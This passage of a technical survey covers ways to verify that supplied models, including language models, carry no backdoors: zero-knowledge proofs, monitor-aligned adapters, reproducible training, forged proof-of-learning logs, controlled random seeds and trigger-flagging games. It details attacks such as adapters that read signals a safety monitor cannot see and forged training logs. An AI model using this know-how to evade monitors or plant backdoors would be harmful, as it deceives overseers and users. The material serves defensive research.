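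Suppose each weight can take any value within its own range, and a recipient wants to know whether some choice of weights and some permitted input together produce an unsafe output. Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class includes every problem in NP, and many complexity theorists expect it to contain harder ones too.

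The result holds even for networks with no nonlinear function at all, whose nodes only add up their weighted inputs. When the weights of such a network are fixed, the usual verification questions have fast solutions, because the output is a linear function of the input. When the weights can vary, the network multiplies unknown numbers together. The proof uses this to turn a known hard problem into a question about a network:

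1. The known problem is to find numbers within given ranges that satisfy equations of the forms a + b = c and a × b = 1.
2. Fix the network's input at 1. A node that receives it through a weight *a* then has the value *a*, so nodes can represent the unknown numbers.
3. To express a + b = c, require the values of three nodes to satisfy that equation.
4. To express a × b = 1, pass *a* through a connection whose weight is *b*, and require the result to be 1.

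In step 4, the same number must be both a node's value and a weight, so the construction uses one weight on two connections. Convolutional networks routinely share weights this way. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when the ranges are independent and no two connections share a weight, or when only one weight can vary.

Narrowing the ranges doesn't help in the worst case. The problem stays complete even if the permitted changes shrink as the network grows, in proportion to one over any fixed power of the number of weights. For networks with ReLU neurons, it is correspondingly hard to prove that every choice of weights in the box is safe.

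The best complete verifiers treat the weights as constants, which keeps the problem linear apart from the choices at each neuron. Simply making the weights variable doesn't work, because the equations would then contain products of unknowns. A recipient can still use looser methods, such as interval arithmetic, that certify some safe regions and miss others. Once a model has arrived, its weights are constants, so the recipient can use ordinary verification. Wurm's theorem matters more to someone who wants to approve future updates in advance, or who runs a model on analogue hardware that never reproduces the weights exactly.

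### Proving the form of a change

A supplier may not want to reveal the edited weights, for example because producing them took expensive private data. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes a way for the supplier to prove that a hidden model differs from a public one only in a permitted way. The supplier first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties them to one set of weights without revealing it. They then give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that the claim is true and reveals nothing else.

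The supplier can claim a limit on the change's Euclidean size, its rank, or the number of weights it affects. For rank, the protocol uses the fact that a matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* products of a column and a row. The supplier commits to the columns and rows, and the recipient then writes the change and the sum as polynomials and checks that they match at a random point. A change of higher rank than claimed passes with probability less than 2⁻²⁴³ for matrices of up to 4,096 rows and columns. Shang and colleagues also prove that no short proof can exist for a change with no special structure, and the work of checking such a change must grow in proportion to the number of weights.

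The protocol's guarantee for Euclidean size is weaker than stated. The protocol adds up the changes to all the weights with random plus and minus signs, repeats this several times, and accepts if every total is below a threshold. For a size limit of 1 and an error rate of 1%, it uses 19 totals and a threshold of 4.06. According to the theorem, a change larger than 1.34 should almost never pass. But if a change of size 1.4 involves many weights, each total roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1.4, and the change passes about 93% of the time. The protocol rejects such a change 99% of the time only once its size reaches about 3.3. More totals or a lower threshold would presumably fix this.

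A recipient who has both sets of weights doesn't need any of these proofs, because they can subtract one from the other and measure the difference. In either case, passing is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoors. Garg and Goel's edits were small, a rank-1 edit can change a chosen output, and the editing attack that Tanveer studied changed very few parameters. Shang and colleagues state that compliance doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

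### An adapter that reads only what a monitor reads

A more specific limit on the form of a change can rule out one kind of hidden behaviour completely. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) considers an adapter for a public language model that runs alongside a safety monitor. The model represents each token by a list of numbers *x*. The monitor multiplies *x* by a fixed, public matrix M and bases its judgement on the result.

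Some changes δ to *x* do not affect the monitor's reading, because Mδ = 0 and therefore M(x + δ) = Mx. An adapter could therefore respond to a signal δ that the monitor cannot detect, however strong the signal is.

A low-rank adapter is a product BA. The read matrix A picks out the features of *x* that the adapter uses, and the write matrix B turns them into a change in the model's calculations. The certificate requires

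A = CM for some matrix C.

The adapter's effect is then BAx = BCMx, which depends on x only through Mx. If Mδ = 0, then BAδ = 0, whatever B contains. Any read matrix A that maps to zero every vector M maps to zero can be written as CM, so the condition is no stricter than necessary.

Take a model that represents each token by four numbers, and a monitor that reads the first two:

M = [ 1 0 0 0 ; 0 1 0 0 ].

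A read matrix with the single row (3, −1, 0, 0) passes because it equals CM with C = (3, −1). The row (3, −1, 0, 0.2) fails because the last two entries of CM are zero for every C. With this second row, the adapter's reading of the input (0, 0, 0, 5) is 0.2 × 5 = 1, while the monitor's is (0, 0), the same as for no signal. The 0.2 is only 6% of the size of the rest of the row, so a limit on size might well have allowed it, but the certificate rejects any nonzero value in the last two entries.

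Dahlem and Vieira built adapters in this form because they couldn't reliably find the hidden channel by inspection. In GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model, *x* has 768 numbers, and their first monitor ignores 640 of the 768 possible directions. A random adapter has 91% of its Euclidean size in those directions because there are so many of them. An honestly trained one had 88%, so heavy use of unmonitored directions is normal.

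### How the supplier proves it

The recipient can calculate M from the public model, so the supplier doesn't get to choose a convenient one. The supplier can then prove that A = CM without showing A or C:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to A and C.
2. The commitment determines ten random lists of numbers, so the supplier can't design A to suit them.
3. The checker calculates m = Mr for each list *r*.
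4. The supplier proves in zero knowledge that Ar = Cm for all ten.

In the failing example, with C = (3, −1), the two sides differ by 0.2 times the fourth number in *r*. The test misses this difference only if that number is zero in all ten lists. Each number has about 2¹³ possible values, so the chance of a miss is about 2⁻¹³⁰, assuming the underlying cryptography is secure.

Dahlem and Vieira measured the costs on GPT-2:

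| Certificate | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, without the hidden commitment | 6.4 seconds | 96 milliseconds | 5.5 KB |
| One layer, with it | 48 seconds | 347 milliseconds | 6.0 KB |
| All 12 layers, with it | 555 seconds | 4.1 seconds | 70 KB |

These figures are low because the proof covers only the adapter and doesn't require running the language model. Most of the proving time is spent on the commitment, which the supplier needs to make only once.

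Someone who runs the adapter needs A, so the secrecy applies only to outsiders such as a regulator or a model repository. The recipient gets A and C and can check the multiplication directly. The check takes about 31 milliseconds per layer and is exact because the supplier stores the numbers in a fixed-point format that avoids rounding.

Existing adapters will generally fail the check, since honest training also uses unmonitored directions. A recipient with the weights can make one pass by deleting the part of A that lies in those directions (in the example, replacing 0.2 with 0), but this may make the adapter less useful. Adapters trained in the restricted form from the start lose very little performance. On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters limited to a quarter of the directions kept 98–99% of the improvement that unrestricted ones achieved on two instruction-following tasks.

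### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate limits what the supplier added. The original model may already respond to directions that the monitor doesn't cover, and a low-rank adapter usually can't cancel that response. Dahlem and Vieira reduce the problem by extending M to cover the directions in which the original model responds most strongly. For one attention head in GPT-2, adding 160 directions lowered the strongest unmonitored response from 6.1 to 1.8. The safety monitor then has to cover those extra directions while the model is running; otherwise the adapter can read signals that the monitor doesn't.

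A bad choice of M makes the certificate nearly useless, and this can't be detected from the adapter's performance. In the half-billion-parameter model, adapters were about equally useful under three ways of choosing a quarter of the directions. But the public model kept none of its strongest response to the unmonitored directions under the best choice, 43% under another and 89% under a random choice.

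The tested certificate also covers only the value path, the part of an attention layer that determines what information one token passes to another. Changes elsewhere in the network need separate bounds. Each certificate covers one layer, so a supplier could make changes in any layer that lacks one. The recipient must also make sure that the software running the model uses the weights they checked.

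Even within the value path, a backdoor can use the directions that the monitor reads. Dahlem and Vieira built a rank-1 adapter that met the condition exactly and passed every check, yet affected the model's output seven times as much on a trigger prompt as on other prompts. The write matrix is unrestricted, so the certificate doesn't limit what an adapter does with a signal it is allowed to read. The trigger changes the monitor's readings in such a case, but the monitor detects the backdoor only if it recognises the change as suspicious.

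## Verifying how the model was trained

A supplier can hide a backdoor well enough to pass every test of the finished weights. It's much harder for them to make an honest training run produce it. Training is a computation, and its result depends on four inputs: the code and its settings C, the data D, the starting weights W₀ and the random numbers *r*, which decide such things as the order of the examples. The final weights are

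W = Train(C, D, W₀, r).

Once the supplier and the recipient have agreed on all four, honest training can produce only one set of weights, W, apart from small rounding differences. The recipient then only has to check whether the delivered weights match W, and doesn't need a list of possible triggers or a collection of clean models for comparison.

There are four main ways to check. All of them need the supplier's cooperation, usually from before training starts.

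| Method | What the supplier commits to | What the recipient can check | Who does most of the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and provenance record | The file and a description of its history | Who released them, and that nobody has altered them since | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| Training again | All four inputs | That the weights match | The recipient or a hired third party | Up to the full cost of training |
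| Proof-of-learning | The data and regular snapshots of the weights | That sampled stretches of training lead from one snapshot to the next | The supplier stores, the recipient samples | A fraction of the cost of training, plus storage |
| Zero-knowledge proof | All four inputs, some of them hidden | Every arithmetic step | The supplier | Very high for the supplier, seconds for the recipient |

### Signatures and provenance records

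Gu and colleagues recommended signing models. The supplier computes a hash of the weight file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. A provenance record adds the supplier's account of the data, code and base model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed record of this kind. For each training example, the record stores the source, the licence, a hash of the code that processed the example and a label for the rules that apply to it. The supplier combines these entries into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Before training, the supplier publishes this final hash, together with hashes of the starting weights and of the rules for choosing data. If the record has a million entries, the supplier can later prove that a particular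 example is among them by revealing about 20 hashes.

Publishing a training record in advance stops the supplier from changing it later, but the record may have been false from the start. A supplier could commit to a clean dataset, sign the record and deliver weights edited by hand, because nothing in the record connects the data to the weights. The recipient would still know who was responsible for the record and would have a fixed set of inputs, which the stronger methods need.

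### Training again from the same inputs

The recipient can make that connection by repeating the training and comparing the results. However, the rounding differences that Chen and colleagues exploited in compilers also occur between honest training runs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101.

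Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from bitwise reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware produce results identical in every bit. A recipient whose hardware differs from the supplier's needs bitwise reproducibility.

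Software can make results reproducible by fixing the order of operations. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that does this for common machine-learning operations. Fixing the order can slow computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed for one implementation, made for running models rather than training them. The paper also reports that the system used to train DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end.

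*CertiSum* (November 2026) reduced this overhead for training in MXFP4, a format that stores numbers in about four bits. Products of such short numbers can often be added without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum identifies these sums and uses exact methods for the others. Training was bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and often ran faster than training in a common 16-bit format. For models trained this way, rounding is no longer a good reason to accept an approximate match.

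Exact matching also lets recipients share the work. Open-1B's developers released a tool for checking any single step of its pretraining on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, one of them false, and each recipient checks 100 steps at random. Together, a thousand recipients would have a 63% chance of finding the false step, and 5,000 would have a 99.3% chance. Nobody would need to trust the person who reported it, because anyone could repeat that step and get the same bits. But this requires the supplier to publish the training data and the weights at every step that someone might check.

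A client who outsources training can also pay to have parts of the run duplicated. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the client splits the run into parts, sends randomly chosen parts to several cloud companies and compares their results. Unlike detectors that search finished weights for known traces, this method requires no assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, but it does rely on the companies not colluding.

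### Proof-of-learning and how people forged it

Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check, proof-of-learning, in 2021. As *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes it, the trainer hands over the dataset, snapshots of the weights at regular intervals, and a list of the examples used between snapshots. The verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts if

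‖repeated weights − logged weights‖ ≤ ε,

where the tolerance ε allows for rounding differences.

The method was meant to settle who had trained a model. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a log for a stolen model would take as much computation as training one. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* points out that they hadn't proved this, and presents forgeries that take less. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes a class of attacks in which the forger writes the series of snapshots first, then invents data and a training algorithm to fit.

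The tolerance can let a forged training record pass. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the backdoored weights are a distance of 50 from a random starting point. The forger divides the straight line between them into 5,000 steps of length 0.01, records a snapshot at each step, and supplies data on which training hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats the training from any snapshot, it ends about where it began, which is within 0.01 of the next snapshot. Every check passes, though no real training led to the final weights.

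Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep networks learn. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) discusses another difficulty: different training data can lead to the same final weights, so a valid-looking log doesn't establish which data the trainer used.

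A recipient who fixes the data, code and random numbers beforehand removes most of the forger's freedom, since the forger can no longer invent data to suit the snapshots. The recipient must still allow some tolerance for differences between honest runs. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tightened this tolerance in *OVIG* by comparing gradients instead of distances between weights. They measured how much honest runs differed across ten graphics processors and set a limit for each part of the distribution of differences, so that an overall average couldn't hide a large change to a few weights. With the training configuration fixed, the method rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals.

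Su and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards a chosen mistake as hard as they allowed. The attack never succeeded against their method, but it got past proof-of-learning and the duplicate-run method in at least one setting each. This is good evidence that their method resists one strong attack, but it is not a proof. They claim to catch only tampering that shows up in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that help determine each step.

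### Why a few random checks aren't enough

Random checks are much better at catching a lazy supplier than a malicious one. Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the recipient repeats ten of them at random. A supplier who skipped the work in half the intervals would escape about once in 1,000 attempts, but one who cheated in only one interval would escape 99% of the time.

A supplier may need only one interval between snapshots to insert a backdoor. It can train honestly, edit the weights in that interval and then resume honest training. A careful recipient would always check the last interval, so the supplier would make the edit earlier, and the backdoor would have to survive the remaining training. Hong and colleagues' edits survived five passes of fine-tuning on clean data, but an edit made early in a long run might not last.

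Su and colleagues' checks added 14.3% to the cost of computation. That pays for repeating at most about a seventh of the run, so a single false interval would escape at least six times in seven. They make up for this with a deposit, which the supplier loses if caught. If the chance of detection is *p* and successful cheating is worth *B*, then, ignoring fees, cheating doesn't pay as long as

deposit > B(1 − p)/p.

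With p = 1/7, the deposit must be more than six times *B*. Such a deposit can deter a supplier who wants to save on computing, because the client can estimate the saving. It is harder to set a deposit that deters a backdoor in a bank's loan classifier, because the client can't easily estimate what the backdoor would be worth to an attacker.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers the whole run and can keep the data and weights secret. It works roughly as follows:

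1. The supplier publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the random numbers.
2. The supplier rewrites each training step as additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.
3. They prove the matrix multiplications with random checks, and handle functions that are awkward to express this way by looking up values in an agreed table.
4. They prove that each step starts with the weights that the previous step produced, and can combine the proofs into one certificate.
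5. The recipient checks the certificate and confirms that the last commitment matches the delivered file.

A verifier can use randomness to check a computation with much less work than repeating it. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product P, the verifier can choose a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and compare A(B*r*) with P*r*, which takes only three million. Practical systems use a protocol called sumcheck, which extends this idea so that the verifier doesn't have to read the matrices.

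Proving how a model was trained takes the supplier a lot of computation. The table gives figures for several systems, mostly from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Kaizen and ZKAudit, two earlier systems, proved the training of image classifiers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps in training an adapter while the base model stayed fixed.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Committing | Proving | Checking | Size of proof |
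|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million parameters | Included in proving | 328 s | 6 ms | 9 KB |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s | 130 ms | 1.6 MB |
| zkLoRA | One adapter step on one example | Base model of 3–13 billion | 156–554 s | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s | 136–233 MB (commitments only) |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | 0.4 s | 17–20 MB |

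The model in the last row is much larger than those in the first two, but its proof doesn't cover training. In zkLLMPoT, the supplier commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test text, and the supplier proves what score the model gets on it. Committing first prevents the supplier from tailoring the weights to the test. But this is only a more secure version of the accuracy test that BadNets passed. Liang and colleagues also didn't time a complete proof, and their times are totals of separately measured operations.

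Among these systems, Kaizen proved the training of the largest model in which all the weights were updated. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 690 times as large as that model, and one with a trillion parameters is about 99,000 times as large. If Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a single training step of the 7-billion-parameter model would take a week. Newer proof systems that run on graphics processors are faster, so they would probably take less time.

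For adapters, the gap in model size is smaller and the main obstacle is the number of steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving an adapter step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At Liao and colleagues' slowest rate of 249 seconds per example, proving one pass over 200,000 examples would take a single processor about 19 months, not counting the commitments. Splitting the work among many processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total processor time. Akgül and colleagues report faster proofs of 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final certificate of 4 to 6 MB that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. They don't give the size of the base model, so it's unclear how much of the gap they have closed.

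A proof costs 1,000 times as much as training, so a recipient who is allowed to see the data would do better to repeat the run. A proof makes more sense when the data must stay private or when many recipients want assurance, since one proof serves them all. Trusted hardware is a faster alternative that can also protect private data. It uses a chip that signs a statement of what code it ran. The recipient has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to attack the chip.

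### The proof covers rounded arithmetic

Because these proofs use whole numbers, they apply to a rounded version of training. Das, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) that such proofs don't directly establish anything about the exact result. If a supplier trains in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then proves a rounded run, the proof covers slightly different weights. The simplest solution is to agree on the rounded procedure and deliver the weights it produces. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2–3%.

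Das and colleagues devised a proof system in which both sides can use approximate arithmetic. If C(x) is the exact result and y the claimed one, the verifier always accepts an honest prover when |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀ and almost always rejects when |y − C(x)| > Δ. Between the two limits, it may accept or reject. The result is theoretical, and the precision the system needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the calculation. A training run would have an enormous number of layers because it repeats the whole network's calculation at every step.

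### Someone else has to choose the random numbers

Even a perfect proof of training can certify a backdoored model if the supplier chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor and Bogdanov and colleagues' collisions both depend on tampered random numbers, and every training step after those numbers are drawn would pass an exact check.

The remedy is to generate all the random numbers from a short seed that the supplier doesn't control. The two sides can create one together:

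1. The supplier fixes the code, settings and data, and publishes their hashes. They also choose a secret random number *a* and publish its hash.
2. The recipient chooses a random number *b* and sends it to the supplier.
3. The supplier reveals *a*, and the recipient checks it against the hash.
4. Both sides combine *a* and *b* bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.
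5. A standard generator expands the seed into every random number the run needs.

The seed is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Neither side can adapt its number to the other's, because the supplier committed to *a* before seeing *b*, and the recipient had seen only the hash of *a* when choosing *b*. A supplier who dislikes the result could refuse to reveal *a* and ask to start again, so the recipient should treat a refusal as a failure.

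The order of these steps matters because a supplier who knew the seed before fixing the data could choose examples to suit it. A supplier who could try many seeds and keep the best would also be more likely to get a useful accident. An accident with probability *q* turns up in *N* attempts with probability at most *Nq*, and a one-in-a-million accident becomes quite likely after a million attempts. Trying a seed takes little computation when the supplier can see what they want in the starting weights, without training the model.

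Retrying wouldn't be enough for some attacks. To plant a particular pattern in a first layer with 100 outputs, the supplier described by Bogdanov and colleagues needs all 100 outputs to be almost zero. If each output independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being almost zero, the probability that all of them would be is 10⁻³⁰⁰ per try.

A private exchange between one supplier and one recipient doesn't help anyone else who downloads the model, since the two could be working together. A public model needs a seed that everyone can check, such as the result of a public draw held after the supplier has published the other inputs. The seed also has to determine everything random in the run, including the order of the data. Akgül and colleagues' public mode does this for the choice of examples, so anyone can use the published seed to work out which examples the model saw at each step. Their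 private mode hides both the choices and the seed, so an outsider can't tell whether the supplier picked a convenient order. Earlier attackers used only natural data and planted backdoors by choosing its order.

If the recipient accepts any result within a tolerance for rounding differences, the supplier can also choose among the acceptable results at each training step. Bit-for-bit reproducibility removes that choice.

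### What a perfect proof leaves open

A flawless proof and a seed that nobody could influence do not rule out poisoned data. How much this matters depends on who provided the data. In the outsourcing arrangement that Gu and colleagues studied, the recipient sends the data, so the supplier has no chance to poison them, although someone else may have done so earlier. When a recipient downloads a finished model, the supplier has usually chosen the data. If the data are secret, the proof establishes only that the supplier used the dataset they committed to.

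Recipients can learn a little about a secret dataset. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZKAudit lets an auditor request the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor could count how many examples contain a suspicious phrase, but would have to know which phrase to look for.

The agreed training procedure may also be flawed. Hong and colleagues describe attacks in which someone alters the training code, for example by adding a hidden aim to the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. A proof would then certify that the supplier had followed the malicious code exactly. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, so the recipient can read it. Some suppliers may refuse to provide such proofs because the procedure is often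 a trade secret.

The starting weights also need to be checked. A model trained from scratch can start from weights generated by a seed, but fine-tuning starts from an existing model, including any backdoor it contains. A full guarantee would also need a proof of that model's training, and such proofs are not yet practical for large language models.

The proof also covers the process only up to the committed weights. If the supplier compresses the model after training and releases only the compressed version, that file won't match the commitment unless the agreed procedure includes compression. A recipient who compresses or compiles the model could still activate a dormant backdoor planted through poisoned data.

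### Does this reduce the supplier to a data poisoner?

A supplier who must prove the code, the starting weights and the random numbers can arguably do no more than a data poisoner. This is an inference, not a published theorem, and whether it is true depends on what "data poisoner" means. If the term broadly means someone who can choose the training data but not tamper with the training, the inference follows almost directly, because the code, starting weights, random numbers and data together determine the final weights, and the supplier controls only the data.

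The broad sense isn't enough for Kaneko's theorem, which says that poisoning can't install a trigger rule too hard to learn from examples. The theorem has stricter conditions:

| Condition in Kaneko's theorem | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The random numbers don't depend on the secret rule | Yes, if the supplier couldn't influence the seed |
| The starting weights don't depend on it | Yes, if they come from the seed; for fine-tuning, only if the original model is trustworthy |
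| The architecture and settings don't depend on it | Only if someone other than the supplier chose them |
| The rule affects the data only through the labels | No |
| The training inputs come from the distribution on which the attacker will use the backdoor | No |

The last two conditions fail because a commitment fixes the dataset without limiting what the supplier puts in it. The supplier could calculate training inputs to suit the secret, and the training run would process them as specified.

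It isn't clear how much a supplier could gain from this. The cryptographic backdoors that Kaneko discusses enter through the training randomness, direct weight edits or a function that the attacker chooses outright. A complete proof with an independent seed would block all three. Kaneko doesn't name a backdoor that works through specially calculated training inputs alone, but doesn't prove that one is impossible.

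A recipient could meet the remaining conditions by choosing the inputs and asking the supplier only to label them. The theorem would then apply if the attacker used the backdoor on the same kind of inputs. Kaneko extends it to data derived from such labels, such as the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to train chatbots. The supplier could no longer install a cryptographic trigger rule but could still install an ordinary backdoor, because a rule such as "answer seven if the corner pixel is bright" is easy to learn from labels.

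## Protecting outputs when the model cannot be cleared

A recipient may have to use a model that no detector, proof or training record has cleared. They can still try to protect its individual answers by flagging triggers as they arrive or by correcting the answers so that a backdoor would have no effect. Neither approach requires deciding whether the model is backdoored, so the theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule them out. Those theorems apply to a recipient who has only the model to examine, whereas someone flagging triggers also has the suspicious input.

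### Flagging a trigger that chance has picked

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes flagging as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker may change the model in any way, so the game covers direct weight edits as well as poisoning. Let F be the class of functions available to the attacker, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute with different weights. Each function outputs 0 or 1.

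1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* by drawing it from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that answers differently from f on the trigger but on very few other inputs:

   f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

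The defender sees the whole model and can run it on more inputs drawn from D, but never sees the other function and so can't compare the two. Their confidence is the probability that they answer correctly against the best possible attacker, and guessing gives ½.

Suppose a supplier is about to deliver a loan classifier when an applicant offers a bribe. The supplier adjusts the model to approve this applicant and to treat almost everyone else as before. The game fits this case well if the applicant is ordinary, because the supplier did not choose the applicant.

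If the attacker could choose the trigger, even a very simple class of functions would be impossible to defend. Let F contain the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker picks x* at random and chooses as f the function that outputs 1 on x*. They then choose as f* the function that outputs 1 on some other random input, so f and f* differ on only two inputs. Whether the defender receives f or f*, the function outputs 1 on one random input and comes with another random input on which it almost certainly outputs 0. The two cases look the same, so no test can do better than guessing.

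The attacker has won by removing a backdoor that was already in the original. When two functions are nearly identical, nothing about them shows which is the honest one, so the rules settle it by requiring the attacker to commit to f before x* is chosen at random.

### How VC dimension limits the supplier

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least c, and 0 otherwise" can give any single number either label. But no such rule can output 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger, so the class has VC dimension 1.

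Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence, for a defender with unlimited computing power, is

max( ½ , 1 − constant × d × ε ).

The full proof bounds the constant by showing that the best method's failure rate is between ½(d − 1)ε and 15dε. The rate never has to exceed 50%, because the defender can always guess. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, these bounds give the following figures.

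| Share of inputs changed (ε) | Failure rate is at least | Failure rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.05% | 1.5% |

If the attacker changes one answer in a million, the defender can do no better than guess. If the attacker changes one in a billion, the defender fails between once in 2,000 tries and once in 67 tries.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a bound on the supplier's freedom. It depends only on how flexible the architecture is and how many answers changed, not on which weights the supplier changed or how cleverly. A smaller ε, meaning a backdoor that affects fewer inputs, makes the backdoor easier to flag when its trigger arrives, because the rest of the model's behaviour is then a better guide to what the original would have answered. However, it also makes the backdoor harder to find by testing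 the model.

The bound is much less helpful for large models. Kaneko notes that a network's VC dimension grows polynomially with its number of parameters, and describes a related bound as loose at the scale of current language models. If a model with 7 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 7 billion, the guarantee would be better than guessing only if the supplier had changed fewer than about one in 210 billion answers.

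A secret password could easily be that rare in ordinary prompts. But then the trigger wouldn't be a random draw from those prompts, as the game requires. The same is true of Gu and colleagues' stop sign with a sticker on it, if D consists of ordinary street photographs. The theorem covers a supplier who wants the wrong answer on an input that looks like any other. Most backdoors in earlier experiments used triggers that the attacker had designed, and the theorem guarantees nothing for those.

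### Relearning the model and taking a vote

The defender's method in the proof is to work out what the original model would have answered, using only the model they were given:

1. Draw m − 1 inputs from D and label them by running the supplied model.
2. Predict the label of the suspicious input from these examples alone. A method published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 does this with an error rate of at most d/m.
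3. Repeat both steps r times with fresh inputs, and take the majority prediction.
4. Raise the alarm if the majority disagrees with the supplied model's own answer.

A backdoored model still gives the same answer as the original on nearly every input. A small enough sample of its answers will therefore usually contain only answers the original would also have given. A prediction based on that sample approximates the original's answer, even on the trigger, where the backdoored model's answer is different.

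A single prediction can fail in two ways. The sample may include an input whose answer the attacker changed, which happens with probability at most (m − 1)ε, or the prediction method may make a mistake. A larger sample makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely. Christiano and colleagues set m at about 1/(5ε), so that each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including a changed answer. Because the samples are independent, the chance that changed answers affect a quarter or more of the votes is at most e^(−r/200), which is negligible with enough votes. Voting doesn't reliably correct mistakes by the prediction method, because an input that is hard to predict from one sample may be hard to predict from all of them. These mistakes account for the remaining failure rate, 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

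If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, each vote needs 200 million examples. Reducing e^(−r/200) to 0.001 takes about 1,400 votes, so the defender would run the supplied model 280 billion times. They could do most of this work once if each vote came from a trained copy they could keep. But then they might as well use the 1,400 copies and discard the supplied model.

The other half of the theorem is that no method can do much better. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives them random labels to make f, and then flips the label of one input chosen at random. The result is another random labelling, and because the class can fit any labelling of these inputs, the flipped label breaks no pattern.

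### When the defender has limited computing power

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't yet give a practical defence. But some classes of functions are efficiently learnable. This means a polynomial-time algorithm can use a reasonable number of labelled examples to produce a rule that is almost always right, whatever the distribution of examples and whichever function in the class labelled them. The defender can replace the slow method with this algorithm and keep the vote. Every efficiently learnable class therefore has an efficient defence, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in the size of the problem.

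Kaneko's theorem about poisoning relies on a similar connection between learning and defence, but it requires only the trigger rule to be learnable. Here the whole function the model computes must be learnable, which is a much stronger condition.

Without that condition, the attacker may win. Christiano and colleagues consider the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express any efficient computation on a fixed number of bits. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as Kalavasis and colleagues did for their undetectable backdoors. The honest function is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker builds the backdoored version with a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, and writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the program. The modified key doesn't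 reveal what the right answer would have been, so no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game, since the two programs differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, so the obstacle is entirely computational. The defender could also win easily with the original key, and Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the attacker built the function. A supplier's training records might provide that kind of information.

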